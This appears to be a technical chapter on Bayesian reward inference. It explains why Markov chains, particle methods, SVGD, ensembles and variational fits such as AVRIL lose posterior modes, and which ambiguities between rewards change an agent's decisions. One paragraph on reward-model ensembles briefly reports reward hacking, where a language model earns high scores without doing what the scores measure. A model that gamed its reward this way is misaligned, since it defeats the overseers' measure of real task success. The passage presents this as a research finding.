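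The method is still approximate. The inner chain runs for a limited number of steps, so ξ′ only roughly follows the right distribution. When there are several demonstrations, the published algorithm also uses the same ξ′ for all of them, but an exact correction would need an independent artificial trajectory for each.

Double Metropolis-Hastings corrects the chain's target distribution, but it does not help the chain move between modes, because each proposed reward is still close to the current one. The inner chain also makes small changes, starting from a real demonstration. If good trajectories can pass an obstacle on either side, the inner chain may generate only those on the demonstrated side, and the estimate of the correction will then also be wrong.

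## Why particle sets, ensembles and variational fits lose modes

A single Markov chain is in only one mode at a time. Particle methods and ensembles keep many candidate rewards, which can be spread across modes, and variational methods fit a whole distribution at once. All three can still miss a mode, or find every mode but give them the wrong probabilities.

### How resampling deletes a mode

*Sequential Monte Carlo* starts with N candidate rewards, called particles, drawn from the prior. It then takes in the demonstrations a few at a time and repeats three steps:

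1. Weight. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new data under that reward.
2. Resample. Draw N new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, and give the new particles equal weights. Good candidates get several copies and bad ones disappear.
3. Move. Apply a few Metropolis steps to each particle, so that the copies spread out.

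Resampling stops the program from using computation on rewards that the data rule out, but because it is random, it can also delete rewards that fit the data well.

Suppose 100 particles with equal weights are split evenly between two equally good modes. Multinomial resampling, the simplest kind, makes 100 independent draws, so the new number in the first mode is random, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. If it comes out at 54, the next round has a mean of 54 rather than 50. The number keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 100, and it stays there if no particle can move between the modes.

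Geneticists use the same model for a gene variant that spreads or dies out by chance. Starting from a fraction x in one mode, the average number of resamplings until one mode vanishes is approximately

−2N [ x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) ].

With N particles split between two equal modes, one mode loses all its particles after about 2N ln 2 resamplings on average, which is 139 for 100 particles and 1,386 for 1,000. Each mode is equally likely to survive, so the average over many runs is still correct, but almost every long run ends with all its particles in one mode. If the modes have 90% and 10% of the probability, one is lost after about 65 resamplings on average with 100 particles, and in one run out of ten the larger mode is lost.

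Most programs therefore resample only when the weights are uneven. They compute the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight, and resample when it falls below a threshold such as N/2. In the fork task with 100 particles from the prior, the effective sample size is about 55 after 10 choices of "go" and 40 after 20, so the program resamples once. This adds random variation to the split between the modes, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Resampling after every choice would raise this to about 21 points. Other resampling schemes also reduce the randomness. Systematic resampling, for example, copies every particle exactly once when the weights are equal.

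The order of the data matters too. Suppose that after the 20 choices of "go" we see the demonstrator turn left once. Negative values of w now have 0.2% of the posterior probability, so if the program resamples 100 particles now, there is an 82% chance that no negative value survives. If none survives and the demonstrator then turns right twice, the correct probability of negative values rises to about 98%, but the program has no particles there. If the program had waited until after the right turns to resample, the negative particles would have regained their weight.

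The move step can return particles to a lost mode when the barrier between modes is low. After one choice of "go" the barrier is 0.37 nats, and particles can cross it in a few small steps. After 20 choices it is 12.6 nats, and particles have as much trouble crossing it as the Markov chains of the previous section. A larger population delays the loss of modes, but the number of modes can grow faster than any population. Ten independent fork tasks produce 1,024 equally high peaks, so 100 particles must miss at least 924 of them.

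### Particles that repel each other

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed a particle method (SVGD) without weights or resampling. Every particle moves a short distance in the direction

φ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ,x) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼ k(xⱼ,x) ],

where p is the posterior, the sum runs over all n particles, and the kernel k measures how close two particles are. The usual choice is k(x,x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/h), where the bandwidth h sets what counts as close.

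The first term moves particles towards higher posterior density, using an average of the log-posterior gradients at nearby particles. With the usual kernel, the second term equals (2/h)(x − xⱼ)k(xⱼ,x), which pushes x away from xⱼ. Without this repulsion, the particles would all climb to local peaks and stop. Liu and Wang point out that a single particle has nothing to repel it, so the method becomes ordinary gradient ascent and returns a MAP estimate. The same happens to every particle as h shrinks to zero.

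Repulsion spreads the particles within a mode but does not balance how many particles are in each mode. The peaks of the fork task are 7.66 apart, so with h = 1 the kernel between them is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, and particles at one peak have no effect on those at the other. If 70 of 100 particles start on the positive side, about 70 will stay there.

When the particles start from the prior, about half of them are on each side of zero. That split is correct after 20 choices of "go", because the posterior is symmetric. But after the single left turn, negative values still have a local peak, at −2.09, and about half the particles will climb to it. SVGD would then give negative values a probability of about 50%, when the correct figure is 0.2%.

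### Why slopes do not reveal the size of a mode

SVGD uses the posterior only through the *score*, the slope of its log density, so it doesn't need the unknown constant P(D). But Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, showed that methods relying on the score can miss isolated components of a distribution and the proportions in which its components are mixed.

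In a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred on −4 and 4, the score at x = 3 is 1 if the two have equal probability. If the right-hand Gaussian has only 1% of the probability, the score there changes by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is because the score of a mixture is an average of the components' scores, weighted by the probability that each component produced the point x. At x = 3 that is almost certainly the right-hand component, even if it is rare overall. The proportions noticeably affect the score only in the valley between the modes, where the point at which the score changes sign moves from 0 to about 0.6. Hardly any particles are in the valley to be affected by this change.

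Wenliang and Kanagawa proved that the SVGD update shrinks to zero as the modes become more isolated, whether the particles occupy only one mode or occupy both in the wrong proportions. In their experiments, the particles' final positions depended strongly on their starting positions, and a wide spread of starting positions did not fix this by itself. Adding random noise to the updates brought the proportions closer to the true ones, but finding the correct proportions remained difficult for every algorithm they tried.

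The same problem affects *score matching*, which fits a density to data by matching slopes. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) notes that any reweighting of two disconnected components fits equally well. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) finds that the problem persists even when a method matches second derivatives.

Adding noise can make the score sensitive to the proportions again. With noise of standard deviation 4, the two components of the mixture above overlap, and the score at x = 4 is −0.06 for equal proportions and −0.44 when the right-hand component has 1%. Diffusion models learn scores at many noise levels, and *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that they get the proportions right. *A Diffusive Classification Loss* cautions that training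 averages over all noise levels and the proportions can still be wrong at those where the components are separate. Neither result helps SVGD, which uses only the score of the original posterior. Diffusion models also normally train on samples from the target distribution, which someone inferring a reward does not have.

### Weak repulsion in high dimensions

SVGD can also understate the spread within a single mode. Suppose the particles come from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions. The squared distance between two of them is typically about 2D, so a sensible bandwidth is h = 2D, which makes the kernel about 0.37. In each coordinate, the repulsion between two particles is then about 0.52/D, or 0.26 in two dimensions and 0.005 in 100. The slope of the log density in each coordinate does not shrink as D grows, so the pull uphill outweighs the repulsion and the particles bunch together.

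*Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) analysed this effect, and *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) describes the result as little more than gradient ascent. On a 20-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1, *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) found that the particles had a variance of only 0.35 with the usual kernel. A linear kernel, which suits a Gaussian target, corrected the error. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) recovered the right variance by computing the repulsion along one-dimensional projections, where distances do not grow with the dimension D.

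Reward posteriors are hard for SVGD. With 100 states, shaping alone produces 100 flat directions, and the particles would make these ridges look much shorter than they are. The convergence guarantee in *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) also weakens exponentially with the dimension unless the target becomes smoother at the same time, but the maximum in the Bellman equation puts corners in a reward posterior, like the one at w = 0 in the fork task.

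There is no direct evidence on rewards, and the nearest applications of SVGD are to actions and policies. *Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) uses it to train a set of policies. *Stein-based Optimization of Sampling Distributions in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2025) tested an SVGD-based controller on a task with two correct solutions, swinging up on the left or on the right. The controller's action distribution fell to a single mode, while a modified version kept both. So the failure does occur in practice, but the controller keeps revising its action distribution, unlike a fixed posterior over rewards.

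### Counting the members of an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. Each peak of the posterior has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting weights from which training leads to that peak. The number of models that end up at a peak therefore depends on the size of its basin, which can be very different from the peak's posterior probability. People often use the spread of the models' predictions to measure uncertainty, so this measure also depends on basin size.

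The fork task with one left turn again shows the difference. Gradient ascent from a random draw from the prior ends at the negative peak half the time, so an ensemble would split evenly between the two explanations, even though the positive one is about 500 times as probable. Weighting each member by its posterior density reduces the share of negative values to 0.4%, because the positive peak is 250 times as high. That share is still twice the correct figure, because the negative peak is only about half as wide and the weights don't account for width.

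Population-based searches, such as evolutionary algorithms, repeatedly copy the best candidates and discard the rest, so one of two equally good modes can disappear by chance, as it can under resampling. They also favour high peaks over broad ones, because they copy the best candidates more often. These searches can be good at finding modes, but the final population does not show how probable those modes are.

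In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dropped the equal weights. Their reward model scores a partial solution by the probability that the language model will go on to reach the right answer. Its several output heads share one language model, and each head serves as a hypothesis about the reward. To keep the heads from becoming identical, Qiao and colleagues add the output of a different fixed random network to each one.

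They then weight the heads by how well they predict held-out data. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations of a solution reach the right answer, and two heads predicted success rates of 0.75 and 0.5. The data are

(0.75/0.5)¹² × (0.25/0.5)⁴ ≈ 8.1

times as probable under the first head, so with equal prior weights it gets 89% of the weight. For new solutions, where nobody has run the continuations, a second network predicts the weights. A final step shifts weight towards heads that give lower scores, because reward models tend to overestimate the chances of a weak language model. This step is a deliberate bias towards caution, so the final weights are not posterior probabilities in the ordinary sense.

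The full method predicted success rates better than a standard reward model on four visual reasoning benchmarks. The average Brier score, a mean squared error for probabilities, fell from 0.209 to 0.173. Qiao and colleagues also used the method's scores to pick the best of 16 answers. Without the weights from held-out data, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points on each benchmark. Accuracy varied about as much between training runs, so it is uncertain whether the weights themselves help with choosing answers.

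Even perfect weights can only redistribute probability among the heads already in the ensemble. Qiao and colleagues relate their ensemble to a posterior over all possible rewards, but they assume that the heads are independent draws from the prior. Their trained heads share a language model and a training set, so they may all have missed the same alternative reward function. In early work on ensembles for language models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate *reward hacking*, where a model gets high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. If every member overrates the same kind of bad answer, neither the average score nor the lowest one will reveal the error.

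Ensembles can also exaggerate disagreement. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how they compare, so two members can give the same answers very different raw scores while agreeing about everything the comparison data can determine. Comparing the members' score differences between answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. Qiao and colleagues' heads also avoid it, because they predict probabilities.

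### Fitting one Gaussian to two modes

Variational fits usually minimize this form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their chosen distribution q and the posterior p:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(R) log [ q(R) / p(R) ] dR.

The average is over q, so the divergence is large when q puts probability where p has almost none. It hardly penalizes q for leaving out a region where p is large, because that region then has no weight in the average.

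In the fork task after 20 choices of "go", a Gaussian around the positive peak (mean about 4.4, standard deviation 1.45) has a divergence of 0.76 nats from the posterior. Leaving out half the posterior accounts for log 2, or 0.69 nats, of this. The best Gaussian centred on zero has a standard deviation of 5.3 and covers both peaks, but its divergence is 1.59 nats. It puts 15% of its probability on values of w between −1 and 1, where the posterior has less than 0.1%. The optimizer therefore fits a single peak, and its starting point determines which one.

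The penalty for leaving out equal modes grows only with the logarithm of their number. Choosing one of 1,024 adds log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, however far apart they are, whereas the penalty for covering the valleys between them grows with the valleys' depth. Reversing the divergence to KL(p‖q) would give a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as the posterior, here 0 and 4.8, but this requires averages over p, which are what we set out to compute.

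A variational fit can also miss most of a ridge, even when the posterior has only one mode. Many methods give each reward its own independent Gaussian. Suppose the posterior over two rewards has a standard deviation of 10 along a diagonal ridge and 0.1 across it, so that each reward has a marginal standard deviation of 7.1. Independent Gaussians cannot follow the diagonal, and if they were wide enough to cover the ridge, they would mostly cover the empty space on either side. The best fit under KL(q‖p) gives each reward a standard deviation of 0.14, which makes an almost unidentified reward look precisely known.

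### AVRIL and its single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar fitted a variational reward posterior with a method called AVRIL. Earlier work had avoided repeated planning by using human comparisons between demonstrations, whereas AVRIL needs only the demonstrations themselves. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same divergence, KL(q‖p). In AVRIL, one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second network outputs a single estimate of Q\*. Training maximizes the sum, over the demonstrated transitions, of

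log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q‖prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)).

The first term in AVRIL's objective trains Q to predict the demonstrator's actions. The second keeps the reward distribution q close to the prior. The third links the two networks by penalizing them when the reward implied by Q is improbable under q. This avoids planning, but every reward in a true posterior has its own Q\*, and AVRIL keeps only one Q for all of them. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning Q and q together "theoretically suspect".

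Suppose the prior on the reward in some state is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the fitted Q implies a reward of 0 there. The second and third terms together are then largest when the variance of q is 1 − λ, or zero if λ is 1 or more. The reported uncertainty therefore comes from λ, a setting of the program. With λ = 0.5 the variance is 0.5, whether the demonstrations determine the reward precisely or not at all.

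In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with samples from ValueWalk on their 3 × 3 grid. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower for some states and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal (10) and the obstacle (−30). Bajgar and colleagues attributed this to AVRIL's single estimate of Q. But part of the error arose because AVRIL does not use the transition probabilities and the demonstrator never entered the obstacle, so AVRIL learned nothing about the obstacle's reward. A version that used the transition probabilities corrected this. AVRIL's independent Gaussians also cannot represent the skew and correlations of this posterior.

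Bajgar and colleagues got a similar result in their larger 2026 test, on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only about 52% of states, even with λ chosen to match ValueWalk as closely as possible on ten other grids. A low λ returned the distribution to the prior and a high one shrank it towards a point, consistent with the calculation above. The errors also affected behaviour. On a scale where random actions score 0 and optimal ones 100, the best policy for AVRIL's mean reward scored −22, against 75 for ValueWalk's.

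The same experiment suggests that AVRIL's single Q-function is a more likely cause of these results than its Gaussian settling on one of several modes. Bajgar and colleagues' own variational method also fits a single Gaussian peak, yet its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. Unlike AVRIL, it keeps a whole distribution over Q\*, including the correlations between action values. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of using a single Q-function from that of ignoring correlations.

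AVRIL would show both faults in the fork task. A single Q-function has to make either left or right the better road, so AVRIL would exclude one sign of w even if q were a distribution that can have two peaks instead of a Gaussian.

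## Which differences between modes change what to do

Two modes of a reward posterior can recommend the same action in every state, or opposite actions in the one state where the choice matters most. Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for telling these cases apart. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data of some kind would reveal if R were the true reward. Let g(R) be whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as a policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for this use if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

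f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, rewards that the data cannot separate must all give the same output.

In the fork task, unlimited data on the first choice alone would reveal the size of w but not its sign, so the test compares pairs such as w = 4 and w = −4:

| What we want to compute | w = 4 | w = −4 | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the demonstrator goes | 98% | 98% | Yes |
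| Better road at the fork | Left | Right | No |
| Whether to go if the right road is closed | Go | Stop | No |
| Whether the demonstrator likes hills | Yes | No | No |

Someone who only wants to predict the first step can ignore the second mode. Everyone else in the table needs to know about it.

### Acting where the demonstrator acted

Boltzmann demonstrations in every state determine the reward well enough to choose a policy in the same environment. They don't determine shaping or redistribution over successor states, but neither changes how any two policies compare. A wrong value of α is also harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves the ranking of policies.

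An optimal demonstrator reveals less. If we see all of its optimal actions, we know which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns that A is better than C and C better than B. The agent goes to A under either reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. The error can also matter even if the environment stays the same, when the agent's learning algorithm fails to find the best policy.

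Even noiseless comparisons can fail to distinguish reward functions that have different optimal policies. Suppose a judge ranks three outcomes, and the worst is worth 0 and the middle one 1. The best could be worth 1.5 or 3, since the ranking is the same. An agent choosing between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two should take the middle outcome if the best is worth 1.5 (1 against 0.75) and the coin flip if it is worth 3 (1.5 against 1).

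The test is strict because a single pair of rewards is enough to fail it, even if they are very improbable and the mistake would do little harm. With a posterior, we can take both the probability and the harm into account.

### Acting on the mean reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimizes the expected *policy loss*. The loss of a policy π under a reward R is V\*(R) − V^π(R), the value that π gives up compared with the best policy for R. The proof has three steps:

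1. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards. If R lists the reward of each state and T^π contains the transition probabilities under π, the Bellman equation V^π = R + γT^πV^π gives V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R.
2. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so E[V^π(R)] = V^π(E[R]).
3. The expected loss is therefore E[V\*(R)] − V^π(E[R]). Only the second term depends on π, and the optimal policy for E[R] makes it as large as possible in every state at once.

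Someone with 1,000 posterior samples can therefore average them and plan once.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every norm, meaning many ways of combining the losses in different states, but their proof covers only the sum of the losses. Suppose two rewards are equally probable, and the agent chooses a door in each of two rooms. In room A, the left door loses 10 under the first reward and the right door loses 11 under the second. In room B, the left door loses 10 under the first reward and the right door loses 9 under the second. The other combinations lose nothing. Under the mean reward, left is better in A (an expected loss of 5 against 5.5) and right is better in B (4.5 against 5). With those choices, the agent loses 10 in room A if the first reward is true and 9 in room B if the second is, so the larger of the two rooms' losses averages 9.5. Choosing left in both rooms lowers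 this average to 5, because the agent then loses nothing under the second reward.

The theorem is consistent with Choi and Kim's five-state chain, where the posterior mean made the wrong action optimal in some states. The theorem concerns the loss averaged over the whole posterior, and a policy that does best on average can still be wrong for the true reward.

Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal for the mean reward. If each mode has its own potential, the mean reward is shaped by the mean of the potentials. Scale can change the optimal policy. Suppose a mode with 90% of the probability makes left better than right by 1, and another with 10% makes right better by 10. The mean reward favours right by 0.1. If the second mode's rewards were half as large, the mean would favour left by 0.4. When the demonstrator is optimal, or when α is unknown, the data don't determine the scale, so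 the prior on the size of rewards can determine which action the mean favours.

### The fork task as a decision

Suppose an agent has to take the demonstrator's place in the fork task after observing 20 choices of "go". The posterior is symmetric, so the mean of w is 0. Under the mean reward, stopping, going left and going right are all worth 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. But the average magnitude of w is about 4.5, so nearly every reward in the posterior makes one road much better than the other.

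If the agent must act at once, it is right to be indifferent between the roads, because going left gains about 4.5 half the time and loses about 4.5 the other half. If it could learn the sign of w first, it would always take the better road, which would raise its average return from 0 to 4.5. Seeing the demonstrator choose once at the fork is almost as useful. If the demonstrator turns left, w is positive with probability 0.998, and following that choice yields 4.48 on average.

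Suppose a Markov chain has stayed in the positive mode. Its samples have a mean of about 4.5, so the agent goes left and expects to gain 4.5. Under the correct posterior, going left is worth 0, the same as stopping or going right. The agent is worse off only because it doesn't ask about the sign. Left is better in every sample, so the agent calculates that learning the sign is worth nothing and would not give up even a small reward to learn it. If stopping gave a reward of 1, the agent's immediate choice would also be worse, because it would give up a certain 1 for a gamble worth 0.

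The mean-reward theorem compares fixed policies under a posterior that will not change, so it does not apply to choosing questions. An agent that can learn more about the reward needs to know how the modes differ as well as their average.

### When the transition probabilities change

An agent often acts in an environment that differs from the demonstrator's. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing reward over successor states can then make a learned reward useless. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities where the demonstrator acted and τ₂ those where the agent will act. For any reward, and any number chosen for each state and action, we can redistribute the reward under τ₁ so that its expected value under τ₂ equals the chosen number at every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

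This follows from two linear equations, which require the rewards for an action's possible results to have the old average under τ₁ and the chosen average under τ₂. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so both equations can hold at once. For example, suppose an action leads to x or y with probability one half each, and its true reward is 0 in both cases. A reward of 50 for x and −50 for y also averages 0. If the probability of x rises to 0.6, this reward averages 10, or −10 with the signs swapped.

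Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a slippery grid. When the demonstrator tries to move right, it lands in one of three cells with equal probability, either the cell to the right or the diagonal cell above or below that one. Suppose one reward gives 1 for landing in any of the three, and another gives −1 for the cell to the right and 2 for each diagonal cell, which also averages 1. If both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the agent never slips, the first reward makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

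The theorem allows rewards of any size. If the probability of x rises only to 0.51, we need rewards of 500 and −500 to change the action's value by 10. If the prior limits all rewards to between −10 and 10, the value can change by at most 0.2. Small changes in the environment can therefore be fairly safe in a Bayesian analysis, but only because of the prior, since the demonstrations fit the extreme rewards equally well.

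### Rewards without successor states

The theorem no longer applies if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because there is then nothing to redistribute. Shaping can now cause a similar problem, though, so the reward may still fail to transfer.

If moving from state 2 of the two-state loop now fails half the time, and each action has the same reward whether or not it succeeds, the original and shaped rewards lead to different choices. Under the original reward, the agent should keep trying to move. The shaped reward is −9 for each attempt to move from state 2, 9 for moving from state 1, and −1 for staying in state 2. Under this reward, the agent should stay in state 2, because always trying to move gives that state a value of −34, while staying forever gives −10. The two rewards led to the same choices in the old loop because the shaping term used the old transition probabilities,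 which no longer hold.

If the reward depends on the successor state, shaping is safe here, because a failed move receives the shaping term for staying in state 2 instead of the one for reaching state 1. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that rewards differing only by shaping and positive scaling rank all policies identically under any transition probabilities. Leaving successor states out of the reward removes redistribution but makes shaping depend on the environment. In the loop, rewards that depend only on the state avoid both problems, and only a constant remains free. But this restriction helps only if the true reward also depends only on the state.

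### Watching in more than one environment

Demonstrations from several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. Skalse et al. cite Amin et al. (2017) and Cao et al. (2021), who found less ambiguity after combining behaviour from several tasks.

The loop shows how this works. Suppose we watch a Boltzmann demonstrator with known α both in the original loop and in the version where moving from 2 fails half the time, and the reward depends on the state and action. The first environment leaves a potential Φ free, and the second leaves a potential Ψ free. A change to the reward must be compatible with both, so for every state and action

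Φ(s) − 0.9E₁[Φ(s′)] = Ψ(s) − 0.9E₂[Ψ(s′)],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two sets of transition probabilities. The equation for staying in 1 gives Φ(1) = Ψ(1), and the one for moving from 1 gives Φ(2) = Ψ(2). Moving from 2 then gives 0.9Φ(1) = 0.45Φ(1) + 0.45Φ(2), so Φ(1) = Φ(2). Only a constant potential satisfies all three, and the two flat directions of the original loop shrink to one.

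A second environment can also remove a redistribution, but it needs to differ enough from the first. If an action leads to x half the time in one environment and 60% of the time in the other, and to y otherwise, its expected rewards in the two environments differ by only a tenth of the difference between the rewards for x and y. Estimating the difference between the rewards for x and y from the difference in expected rewards therefore multiplies any measurement error by ten.

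In the fork task, a new environment can nearly remove one mode. Suppose the right road is closed and the demonstrator still chooses "go". Going is now worth w, so a demonstrator with w = −3.83 would choose it only 2% of the time. Averaged over the posterior, this one observation raises the probability that w is positive from 50% to 97.5%, although we still haven't seen the demonstrator at the fork.

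### An agent who sees less than the demonstrator

The agent may also need to behave differently from the demonstrator because it lacks information the demonstrator had. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts a well-known puzzle in which opening one door reveals gold and gives a reward of 10, while opening the other reveals a tiger and gives −100. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is and always opens the door with the gold. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen for a reward of −1. The demonstrator never listens, so an agent that copies it opens either door with equal probability and has an expected return of −45γ, which is −40.5 when γ = 0.9. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, an agent that listens first gets 10γ − 1, which is 8 for the same γ.

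To act well here, the agent needs to infer what the demonstrator wants instead of copying its actions. The reward posterior provides this information, except for the penalty for listening, which can't be inferred from any demonstration. Vuorio and colleagues add a separate prior for such penalties. The prior doesn't have to be accurate in this example, because listening would still be better than guessing if the penalty were 49 instead of 1. They also rescale the inferred reward to a known range so that its scale is comparable to that of the added penalties.

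Vuorio and colleagues' agent never observes rewards. It learns only about the tiger by listening, so the mean reward is still enough to choose the best policy. In the fork task, the agent can learn about the reward itself by asking a question. Vuorio and colleagues also approximate the posterior by a single Gaussian around its highest point. In the fork task, this would keep only one sign of w, so the approximation suits problems where the demonstrations leave just one mode.

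### Choosing under risk aversion

A cautious agent may care more about bad outcomes than about the average one. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. It can depend on features of each mode that no behaviour reveals.

Suppose one mode has probability 90% and another 10%, and the agent chooses between options A and B. The table gives the return of each option under each mode:

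| | Likely mode | Unlikely mode | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Option B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Option A, 10 added to the unlikely mode | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Option B, 10 added to the unlikely mode | 3 | 13 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the cautious agent prefers B. Adding 10 to every return in the unlikely mode makes it prefer A. This addition is equivalent to shaping that mode's reward with a potential of −10 in the starting state, so it doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises that mode's reward. Expected return favours A by 1.5 with or without the addition.

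Measuring policy loss instead of return removes this problem, because the constant appears in both V\* and V^π and cancels. Option A loses 0 in the likely mode and 3 in the unlikely one, while option B loses 2 and 0 respectively. The worst 20% of losses average 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so the agent prefers A. The scale still matters, because doubling the rewards in the unlikely mode raises A's worst-20% average to 3 and the agent switches to B. Even then, A's expected loss is only 0.6, against 1.8 for B.

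A risk-averse agent therefore needs a rule for comparing rewards across modes, such as giving every mode the same range of returns. Demonstrations cannot fully determine this rule because they leave the constants unspecified.

### Choosing what to ask

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use policy loss to decide where a robot should ask for help. Their motivating example is a person who puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup, and these goals have different implications once the cup moves. The method repeats the following steps:

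1. Sample rewards from the posterior with a Markov chain, and find the best policy for the MAP reward.
2. For each state and each sampled reward, compute how much this policy loses compared with the best policy for that sample.
3. Sort the losses in each state and take a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile. This is the *value at risk*.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the state with the highest value at risk, and add it to the data.
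5. Stop when the highest value at risk is below a chosen threshold.

Unlike CVaR, which averages the losses in the tail, value at risk gives only the tail's boundary, so it does not depend on how large the losses beyond that boundary are.

Other methods place questions wherever the posterior is most uncertain about the action or the reward. In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, a method based on uncertainty about actions placed its first two questions next to blue cells. But a robot starting in that part of the grid could not avoid the blue cells, so knowing their reward would not help it. The risk-aware method placed its second question next to a yellow cell. In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, it also reduced policy loss faster than the uncertainty-based method or random questions did.

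In a second experiment, the robot showed a trajectory and the simulated user marked the good and bad parts. A method that maximized information about the reward did better than the risk-aware method for the same number of questions, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds. The experiments therefore give a good practical reason for using policy loss, though they do not show that it picks better questions.

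In the fork task, the two criteria can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the agent may ask the demonstrator either which road they would take or how strong their preference is, to the nearest whole number. The answer about strength carries about 1.83 nats of information, because the size of w could plausibly be anything from 2 to 8, while the answer about the road carries 0.68 nats. But knowing the strength without the direction leaves left and right equally good, so the answer about strength is worth nothing to the agent, while the answer about the road is worth 4.48. Knowing the strength would be useful in a task where the agent has to weigh the better road against some other reward.

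Counting disagreements about actions has a similar weakness. If two modes disagree in one state where the wrong action loses 0.01 and in another where it loses 10, the count treats both disagreements equally. Policy loss distinguishes the two, but only for the tasks we include in the calculation. Someone who does not yet know what the reward will be used for has more reason to reduce uncertainty in general.

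Every criterion here depends on the samples. With samples from the full fork posterior, the policy "go, then left" has a 95th-percentile loss of about 13, so the robot would ask for help. With samples from the positive mode alone, the loss is 0 in every sample, so the robot would stop asking at once. Brown and colleagues add a confidence margin to the estimated quantile, but this covers only the random error from having a limited number of posterior samples, not the error from a chain that has missed a mode.

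### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

A distance between two posterior samples could show whether they differ in a way that matters, but subtracting one reward from the other gives a poor measure. The original and shaped rewards of the loop differ by up to 10 but imply the same behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together and imply opposite behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance, which first removes shaping and then ignores scale. It replaces each reward by a standard version,

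C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ],

where S, A and S′ are independent random states and actions. Raising Φ(s) lowers the shaped reward for leaving s, but it raises the term −R(s,A,S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and of constants.

For the loop, take the states to be equally likely and let each reward depend only on the two states of the transition:

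| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.225 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 1 | −9 | 0.275 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.275 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, as in the loop, and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that allowing zero distance between different functions is useful here because it lets us recognize equivalent rewards whose numbers differ.

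Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards implies a small policy loss, even in an environment neither reward came from, provided the distribution used to compute the distance covers the transitions the optimal policies would visit. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, the constant in the bound can reach 6.4 million times the size of the reward. The theorem still guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound is too loose to tell us much about a distance of 0.1.

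A large EPIC distance does not imply a large loss. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return, so the loss is zero. EPIC also treats redistributed rewards as different even when they produce the same behaviour in the agent's environment.

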